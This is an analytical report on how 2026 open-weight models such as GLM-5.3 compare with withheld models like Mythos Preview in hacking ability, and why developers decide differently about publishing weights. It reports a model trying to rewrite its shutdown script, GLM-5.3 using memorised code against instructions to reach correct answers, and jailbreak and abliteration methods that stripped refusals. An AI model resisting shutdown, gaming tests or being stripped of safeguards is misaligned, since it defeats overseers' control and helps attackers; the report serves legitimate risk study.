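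Even a perfect score on this test would be little evidence of the ability that worried Anthropic. Exploiting an IDOR flaw can be as easy as changing a number, whereas Mythos Preview could independently build sophisticated exploits that took control of a machine despite protections designed to prevent that. An intruder who wants a company's data then still has to get from the first machine to the one that holds it. At the time, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) correctly judged that the evidence supported a narrow claim about assisted security analysis but not broad parity with Mythos. Sivesind's article also advised readers to be sceptical of the exact percentages, though its headline included no such caution.

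### What the government institutes found

The American institute CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The benchmark's tasks come from flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 capabilities, from causing a crash up to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Two closed models on general sale, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, earned 38.1% and 40.7%.

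GLM-5.2 also did worse than Mythos Preview on a set of 285 hacking puzzles, solving 39.3% of them compared with 65.6%. Based on such results, CAISI ranked GLM-5.2 with the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6.

In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one set of competition problems in school mathematics, scoring 98.6% against 99.5%, because the problems had become too easy to separate good models. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Private tests deserve more weight because developers cannot have trained on the answers, even by accident.

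Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) instead asked how old a closed model must be for an open one to equal it. In July it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest suit people with a general technical background, and the hardest require at least ten years in the field. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

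The other kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as a seven-month-old model that was not among the best even when new. The institute treats this evidence as weaker because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

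Together these results gave the lag of four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shrunk.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. Repeated attempts help a model that sometimes succeeds, but probably not one that always stalls at the same step. The institute ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

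The lag is not a forecast. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps the institute had ever observed. The institute warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

### GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own tests

GLM-5.3 reproduced a good part of the withheld models' results. Z.ai's model card compares it with other models on three cybersecurity benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can exploit them.

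| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, solved in 6 hours (of 869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| **GLM-5.3** | **84.5%** | **54.4%** | **130** |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

GLM-5.3 scores highest on CyberGym, but only about seven points separate the best model in the table from the worst. GLM-5.2 nearly equals Fable 5 on this test, so it is no longer much use for ranking the models. Scores differ more on the exploit tests. GLM-5.3 solved over three times as many ExploitGym tasks as its predecessor, but Fable 5 solved nearly twice as many as GLM-5.3.

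Z.ai lists Anthropic's model as "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, and Sivesind explains that it passes high-risk security requests to a safer model. Its listed ExploitBench score is almost double that of Opus 4.8, which would be surprising if the safer model had handled those requests. The cyber figures probably come from Mythos 5, or from Fable 5 with its filters off. If so, Z.ai compared its model with one the public could not use.

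The conditions also affect how Z.ai's GLM-5.3 compares with Kimi K3. Z.ai limited ExploitGym by time and adjusted the clock for each model's usual speed, which is 115 tokens (fragments of words) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write nearly three times as much in six hours. When the limit rose from two hours to six, the number of tasks Kimi K3 solved rose from 36 to 70, while the number GLM-5.3 solved rose from 105 to 130. An attacker willing to wait longer would find the two models closer in ability than the table suggests.

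Semgrep's August test reversed the order of the two models. On IDOR flaws, Kimi K3 scored 36.9% and GLM-5.3 only 23.8%, slightly below GLM-5.2. Semgrep had not yet established whether the drop from GLM-5.2 was a real decline or the usual variation between runs. But Kimi K3 was clearly the weaker model on exploits and had also done badly in the joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, so the Semgrep scores alone would have misled someone about which model was more worrying.

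### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

On September 29, Anthropic published the most direct comparison between a model it had withheld and one that anyone could download. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that models like Mythos Preview had now reached the public, and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival to its closed models. The conclusion also makes the decision to withhold Mythos Preview look wise. But the company gains little by telling customers that a free model nearly equals one of its best.

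*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. It also reports that Anthropic drew 100 tasks at random from an internal benchmark in which a model has to take over the flow of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on none. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

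Figures from Z.ai and CAISI allow a rough check of Anthropic's result without using any of Anthropic's data. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are two to three points above CAISI's. If the gap is the same for GLM-5.3, CAISI would have given that model a little over 50%, compared with the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. This is only an estimate, because the two organisations ran the benchmark somewhat differently, but it agrees with Anthropic's result.

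Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3. In one session the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. In another test they gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them a recent flaw in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and twenty minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

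These demonstrations show what Anthropic's highly skilled experts can do with the model. A beginner would presumably need more than twenty minutes, but the cost is low enough that it would not stop anyone with the skill.

### Tests from outside Anthropic

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This fits with Anthropic's finding, because a model four months behind the best in September should be roughly level with the best of the spring.

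GLM-5.3 still had trouble with longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that require a model to plan a multi-stage attack and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

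Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. In the British tests, open-weight models were also further behind on long attacks than on narrow tasks. Open-weight developers thus seem to catch up sooner on single skills than on combining them, although both comparisons used few scenarios.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust tests of how well models find flaws. Its researchers inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to identify them. In about 80% of the successful runs they reviewed, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original can spot an altered line by comparison, which is much easier than discovering a flaw in code that has always contained it. In some runs, the memorised code only confirmed what the model had already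 found. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it does not necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage in a comparison, but it makes all the models' scores less informative.

In further tests, the researchers forbade GLM-5.3 from reproducing code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Benchmark designers often cut off internet access to prevent cheating, but this does not stop a model from using code it has memorized.

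### Why equal capability is not equal risk

All of these scores measure capability without server-side safeguards, because CAISI tested special versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it without server-side safeguards. An ordinary criminal's alternative to GLM-5.3 is a filtered commercial model, and GLM-5.3 may well be the better tool of the two despite its lower score.

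SaferAI, a non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it.

GLM-5.2 does have refusal training, however, and it refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It usually still refused when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, and an attacker can leave the purpose out too. The British institute also met little resistance from V4-Pro, which refused a few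 tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and complied after a small number of repeated attempts.

ITmedia reports that Anthropic tried stronger methods of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards. When researchers presented a harmful task as part of a fictional security exercise, the model took part 64% of the time. When they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it, as if it had already decided the task was acceptable, it took part 92% of the time. After they altered the weights, the figure was 100%. ITmedia rightly cautions that these figures come from different conditions and do not mean that GLM-5.3's safeguards always fail.

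The researchers altered the weights by abliteration, which identifies and suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. The work took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. The refusal rate fell to about 3% and 2% on two standard sets of harmful requests, and to 12% on a third. The altered model did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few percentage points on some of the cyber tests.

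Anthropic says none of its attacks worked on Claude with safeguards in place. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and outsiders cannot try abliteration on Claude because they do not have the weights. Other closed models have weaker protection. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Anthropic's Fable 5 was reportedly jailbroken. The US government gave that jailbreak as a reason for its order in June, though Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was.

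### What remains unmeasured

Much less is known about how the models compare in biology than in hacking. When GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions, it gave more detail than the American models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed answer that is wrong may be useless to someone trying to make a pathogen. SaferAI's results suggest a lag of a few months in biology as well, but SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, not with Mythos. The British institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

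There is even less evidence from real attacks. Axios reports that the attackers in the automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, but it does not name a model. An agent is the software that lets a model act, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the report does not show that the attackers used a model with published weights.

The length of Mythos Preview's lead depends on the ability measured. For building exploits, the lead ended after nearly five months, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Sivesind reports that in May Dario Amodei gave defenders perhaps six to twelve months before comparable abilities became widely available. Sivesind claims that they arrived within six weeks, with GLM-5.2. CAISI's scores rule that out, but GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than Amodei expected. Counting from when Anthropic first had a working model, rather than from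 the announcement, makes the lead somewhat longer. For attacks on whole networks, the lead may not have ended in August. GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's thirteen scenarios, though Pogorelec gives no score for Mythos Preview on them.

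## Why do developers decide differently about comparable models?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, although the two models were about equally good at building exploits. Developers make opposite decisions like these because they run different tests, compare the results with different baselines, tolerate different amounts of risk, or have different interests in publishing. Several of these causes usually apply at once, and it is hard for outsiders to separate them.

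### Different tests

Some developers publish a model without saying what they tested. Safety results were published for about 31 of the 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to a SemiAnalysis count cited in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

The companies may have run more tests than they published. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for the most serious dangers, but that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such results. A few months later DeepSeek published V3.2, which it said came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested the model's safety beforehand, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran no tests or did not disclose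 them.

Many developers also have no published rules about which results would stop a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such rules, called safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. None of the twelve is Chinese. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, and Mistral both signed the promise in Seoul, but neither is on the list. Once a model is finished and customers are waiting for it, a developer without a framework still has to decide what counts as too dangerous.

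Two developers who both test carefully can get different answers because the result depends on which version they test. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its model V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on November 25, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), in one test the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A developer who tested only the hosted service would see the 12% figure, even though anyone who downloaded the weights would get the model without the filters.

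Testing a model without filters can still underestimate what it could do once published, since people who download it can also retrain it. A developer that wants to know the worst a published model could do has to retrain it too, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### Different baselines

To decide whether publishing a model is dangerous, a developer has to ask what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the extent to which a model increases risk compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model's instructions may look alarming, but publishing the model adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine.

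Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and how, and then identifies the risk that already exists without open models and the defences that already deal with it. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and lists the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. For example, a study that shows a chatbot describing a pathogen doesn't show marginal risk unless it compares the chatbot's users with people who have only the internet.

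This is a good way to reason, but it doesn't settle which models belong in the baseline. GLM-5.3 was far better at building exploits than Kimi K3, the next best open-weight model in Z.ai's tests, so its release added a great deal compared with other open-weight models. But it was well behind Fable 5, which Anthropic was already selling, so a developer who counts hosted models could say that the release added nothing. An attacker can use a hosted model only as far as its filters and account checks allow. A fair baseline would count hosted models at the level a malicious customer can reach, which is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

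### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, it asked whether a hostile expert could make the model exceed one of OpenAI's own danger thresholds, and whether the model would give people abilities that existing open-weight models did not.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models as they thought a capable attacker would. They first removed its refusals by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Then they trained it in the two areas that worried them most. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles with tools for writing and running code.

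OpenAI then tested the retrained model against o3, its closed model, and against open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both areas. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires strong safeguards, so the retrained gpt-oss fell below that level too. It scored slightly higher than the open-weight models on some of the biology tests, but they came close to it on most of those tests without any hostile training. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not substantially advance what open models could do, and these results contributed to its decision to publish.

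OpenAI tested gpt-oss after hostile training, which was a much more serious test than running the model as shipped. It also made the comparison with other open models stricter, because those models had not received such training. But OpenAI's researchers could only try the methods they had in the summer of 2025. People can retrain gpt-oss with better methods for as long as copies exist, and OpenAI can't undo the release if one of them produces a more dangerous model.

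### Passing one rule and failing the other

gpt-oss passed both of OpenAI's comparisons, so OpenAI never had to choose between them. Another model could pass one and fail the other. Suppose a developer decides that any model scoring above 60 on some biology test would give real help to a beginner who wanted to make a weapon. Its new model scores 69. The strongest open-weight model that people can already download scores 68.

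A developer using an absolute threshold of 60 withholds a model that scores 69. If a model scoring 68 is already public, a developer using a marginal rule publishes the new one, because one extra point adds almost nothing to the risk. A developer could follow either rule without misjudging the model. A supporter of the marginal rule can say that withholding the model would deprive honest users of it while attackers still had one nearly as good. A supporter of the absolute threshold can answer that the model scoring 68 should never have been published, and that small additions to risk accumulate. The new model might also be cheaper to run or easier to retrain than the old one, which the score would not show.

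Even an absolute threshold usually includes a comparison, so the two rules differ less in principle than this example suggests. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots could give much help. A developer using a marginal rule compares its model with whatever is available on the day of release, so the baseline rises as more capable open-weight models come out.

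Mythos Preview would have failed both rules, because in April 2026 people could not download anything close to it. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it, to give defenders a head start, was also partly temporary. A developer with that reason can loosen its restrictions once defenders have finished their repairs, but a developer worried about help with pathogens has no obvious date to wait for.

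### DeepSeek's two comparisons

DeepSeek uses both closed and open-weight models as reference points in the policy it announced on December 3, 2026. The company published a 12-page summary in its website's Transparency Center, and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi discussed it in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026).

In each of its four risk areas, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for the planned form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The answer to the last question can differ between the website and a download, so DeepSeek approves the two separately.

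The company then assigns a level in each area. A model gets L1 if it is weaker than the best open-weight model, L3 if it equals or exceeds the best closed models, and L2 if it falls in between. TechNode notes that the overall benchmark ranking does not decide the level, so a mediocre model with one dangerous skill can still get a high level for that skill.

L2 and L3 models need a red-line analysis, which estimates how far the remaining risk is from a level that DeepSeek would never accept. For an L3 model, the analysis must show the margin of safety that the policy requires. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must consider a staged release and apply safeguards, preferably ones that keep working after publication.

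Cleaning dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that can keep working after publication, because it affects what the weights contain.

For each danger, DeepSeek also records how severe and likely the harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the release would add to the risk, alone and combined with other releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

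### A worked example

The example below shows how the rules work, using an invented model called Heron and invented scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A real assessment would use many tests in each area instead of one.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Heron | Best closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 62 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 70 | 66 | 85 | L1 |
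| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 78 | 75 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 35 | 60 | L1 |

Heron is ordinary in most respects but unusually persuasive. DeepSeek cannot publish only the harmless part of the weights, so the L3 for manipulation determines how it must assess the whole model. The company has to investigate how much damage someone could do with a downloaded copy. It might find that a propagandist would still need thousands of convincing accounts, and that platforms remove such accounts quickly. If that leaves enough distance from the red line, DeepSeek records the margin, and the committee can approve publication, provided that Heron also meets the L2 conditions for cyberattacks.

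If the margin is too small, DeepSeek can still seek separate approval to offer Heron on its website, where it can watch for campaigns and close accounts. It can also try to train the persuasive ability out of the model and retest it.

The biology row shows a gap in the rules. Suppose the real danger begins at 60. Heron is past that point, but it gets an L1 because the best open-weight model is slightly stronger. DeepSeek would then need a red-line analysis for manipulation but not for biology. The company could still stop the release, since Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that it will not proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable. But the rules direct the closest examination to models that are ahead of others, so a dangerous model that is not ahead may not receive it.

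DeepSeek also keeps considerable discretion. ChinaTechNews points out that the company sets no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders could therefore see that DeepSeek had published an L3 model but not check its reasons. The company does promise a statement with each model listing the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing, which is more than most of its Chinese competitors have offered.

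DeepSeek says the teams that assess safety are independent of those that manage releases. Its ethics committee includes people from the product and operations teams as well as from safety and legal. Liu doubts that companies will reliably keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek had not yet publicly faced such a conflict when it announced the policy.

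Under DeepSeek's rules, Mythos Preview would have been an L3 for cyberattacks in April, since it was ahead of every model on sale. Anthropic could then have withheld the weights and still offered the model to the public through its website, if it judged the filters good enough. It was stricter than those rules required and gave access only to selected organisations.

### Different tolerance for risk

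Developers who agree about the tests and the baseline may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, and published the weights. A more cautious company could have accepted every number in OpenAI's study and still withheld the model because it considered any increase unacceptable.

Some of this disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Given the same weak evidence, a developer that treats a model as safe until someone shows otherwise will publish it, while one that treats it as dangerous until tests show otherwise will wait. DeepSeek's rules use both approaches, favouring publication at L1 and withholding at L3.

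Z.ai clearly recognised that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous, since it delayed the weights, but it published them after two weeks, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. The two developers may differ in how much risk they tolerate, but they also made their decisions at different times, Anthropic in April and Z.ai in August. By August, defenders had had several months to patch their software, and stronger closed models were on sale. Anthropic might have been more willing to release Mythos Preview then, and Z.ai might have been more hesitant in April, though neither possibility can now be tested.

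The sacrifices a company is willing to make are better evidence of its tolerance for risk than its statements are. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to 刘, and OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Both companies could expect competitors to use the time. These delays affect training, not the publication of weights, but a company that accepts them probably isn't using safety only as a pretext for keeping its weights private.

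A developer's tolerance for risk also depends on who would suffer the harm. If a published model helps criminals steal from a bank, the bank and its customers lose the money. The developer may suffer some bad publicity, but it keeps the users and reputation it gained from the release. A developer can therefore accept a risk that the people exposed to it would reject.

### Different interests

Companies that sell hosted access have the most obvious reason to keep weights private. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, any cloud company could offer Claude without having paid to develop it, and competition would push the price down towards the cost of running it. OpenAI would have the same problem if it published its best models, but it could publish gpt-oss without giving away its main product because o3 was better.

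A company loses less revenue by publishing a model's weights if it earns its money from other products. When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology in the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's rules for the iPhone. If many outsiders build on Meta's model, they also produce tools and improvements that Meta can use.

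Adoption matters even more to a company that few foreign customers know. A developer in Texas might hesitate to send company data to a server in China but be willing to download a Chinese model and run it locally. Publishing the weights gets the model into use, and the company can hope to make money later from hosting, support or better private models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, found that companies were trying various such strategies and that it was uncertain whether the strategies would last. A company that has to start earning from its models may therefore become less willing to publish the weights, for reasons unrelated to safety.

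Chip makers benefit from open models, whoever trains them, because everyone who runs one needs hardware. Nvidia, the largest chip maker, publishes open-weight models itself. Investors in China see the connection too. In early December, Yicai reported that shares in fourteen companies linked to Huawei's Ascend chips had risen by the stock exchange's daily limit after an open release by DeepSeek. Chip makers therefore have a commercial reason to support open weights even if a particular model is dangerous.

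Fear of copying gives developers a reason to withhold weights. Competitors can learn from a hosted model only by collecting its answers, and its developer can try to block accounts that collect too many. With the weights, competitors can examine the model's design and continue training it. A company that is ahead has more to lose from this than one that is catching up. Even if nobody were worried about safety, one would therefore expect the leading models usually to be closed and the challengers open.

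Governments also have an interest in whether developers publish weights. Meinhardt and Nong judge that the Chinese government's support contributed substantially to the success of the country's open-weight models, although it was not the only cause and may not continue. Widespread use of Chinese models abroad gives China influence and makes other countries less dependent on American suppliers. American officials have made a similar case for American models, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models partly so that the world would build on American ones.

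A government's interests can also change. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that, until recently, Chinese rules applied mainly to public online services inside the country, while companies treated the weights they published abroad as research tools and a way to catch up with American rivals. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The article attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to this change in attitude. That is plausible, since the policy came three months later and covers loss of control, but DeepSeek had also been considering the evaluation it commissioned from Concordia, and either could have been enough to prompt the policy.

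### Meta's two decisions

In October 2026 Meta kept one model, Muse Wonder, closed and published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open. Because the same company made both decisions, differences between companies in caution or national loyalty cannot explain why it treated the two models differently.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg had already written in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source, a clear retreat from his enthusiasm for open-sourcing the year before. He gave safety as the reason, but a company also gains commercially by publishing one model and keeping another, since the open one attracts developers and the closed one remains exclusive. Meta's decision fits both explanations equally well.

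Meta's position also differs from Anthropic's in April, because a closed model may still be sold to anyone, whereas ordinary customers could not get Mythos Preview at all. Counting both cases as "withholding" makes Meta look more cautious, or Anthropic more commercial, than their decisions justify.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The companies that signed Microsoft's open letter in July 2026 and Dario Amodei, who answered them, all had money at stake. Many companies that build products on open models would pay more without them, and Anthropic sells closed models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims carefully, but they don't make either argument wrong.

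The best argument for the letter's position is that everyone else has to trust a closed model's developer. If the company overlooks a fault or has a reason to hide it, outsiders may learn about it only after something goes wrong. With the weights, thousands of people can look for faults independently and publish what they find without the developer's permission. Closed models can also fail defenders who need them, as happened at Hugging Face. According to Zhidongxi, DeepSeek also argues in its policy that defences people can adapt and run themselves make society less dependent on any single system that might fail.

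Amodei can grant nearly all of this. His argument depends on there being only one ability that lets attackers move faster than defenders, and he thinks biology may be such a case. Suppose thousands of outsiders examine a published model and discover that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. That discovery comes too late because the people who would misuse the model already have it. Independent scrutiny is useful only if somebody can still act on the results, so for this kind of danger it has to happen before publication.

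He has the better argument on biology, although it depends on a factual claim that public tests have not yet settled. The letter's supporters have a stronger case on software, where defenders can respond faster.

The two positions are compatible for most models, since Amodei accepts the publication of harmless ones, and a company that values openness can still agree to tests before a release. They conflict when a test result is worrying but uncertain, and someone has to decide whether it is enough to stop publication. In December 2026, the developer usually still made that decision, using its own tests and with its own money at stake.

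## Does one developer's release lead others to release?

One developer's release can make another's more likely, but several developers can also publish similar models without reacting to each other. People tend to call both situations a race, although the word fits only some cases.

When several developers judge a danger separately, the most optimistic one publishes. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it would occur even if no developer knew what its rivals were doing. In a race, developers hurry or test less because they expect to gain from being first. Developers may also lower their standards, because each published model makes the next one look less dangerous. These problems need different remedies. Developers could reduce the curse by telling each other what their tests had found, but that would not end a race, and in some theoretical models it makes the race more dangerous.

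### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers have each built a comparable model that is too dangerous to publish. None of them cares about money or fame. They all test carefully, but the tests are imperfect, so each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one of them makes a dangerous model public.

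Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and gave a general formula for it. If each of N agents has a probability p of making the mistake, the probability that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten developers in the example, that probability would be 89%. This can happen even if no developer is reckless or biased, because the highest estimate of the value of releasing determines the outcome, even when the average estimate is about right.

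One of their historical cases resembles the release of a withheld model. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought that nuclear secrecy did more harm.

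The unilateralist's curse is worst for actions that are only moderately harmful. Bostrom and colleagues model each agent's estimate of an action's value as the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the harm is as large as a typical error, one agent has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good idea, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that any of five agents acts is less than 1%. That low figure is reassuring only if developers' errors are small compared with the harm. Their errors may be very large for a danger that nobody has yet seen, such as a model that helps a beginner make a pathogen.

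The 67% figure also assumes that the developers make mistakes independently, but they use many of the same benchmarks, so when a benchmark fails to detect a danger, they all miss it. If the five developers always erred together, the chance of publication would fall to 20%. If a flawed shared test misled all five 10% of the time, and each developer's own mistakes brought its total error rate to 20%, the chance that at least one publishes would be about 50%. But shared mistakes are harder to catch. When the shared test fails, all five developers agree that the model is safe, so none has a reason to warn the others, and a majority vote would not help.

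Excessive caution has much less effect when each developer can publish independently. Suppose the model is safe, but each of the five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. All five would withhold it only 0.03% of the time, so the public would almost certainly get it. If each developer could instead veto publication, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of them blocked the safe model. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

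A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the item most, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. Similarly, a developer can require stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model when others hold comparable ones. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the required adjustment for a case in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one developer could release, it should do so whenever it estimates the value of release to be above zero. If two could, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, about 1.

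Developers can also learn from what others do. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents who treat other people's inaction as evidence suffer less from the unilateralist's curse. Connor Leahy did something like this in 2019, when he talked to OpenAI and others and then kept his copy of GPT-2 private. But a rival's restraint is evidence of danger only if the rival has a comparable model and is withholding it for safety reasons, rather than just to sell access. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies.

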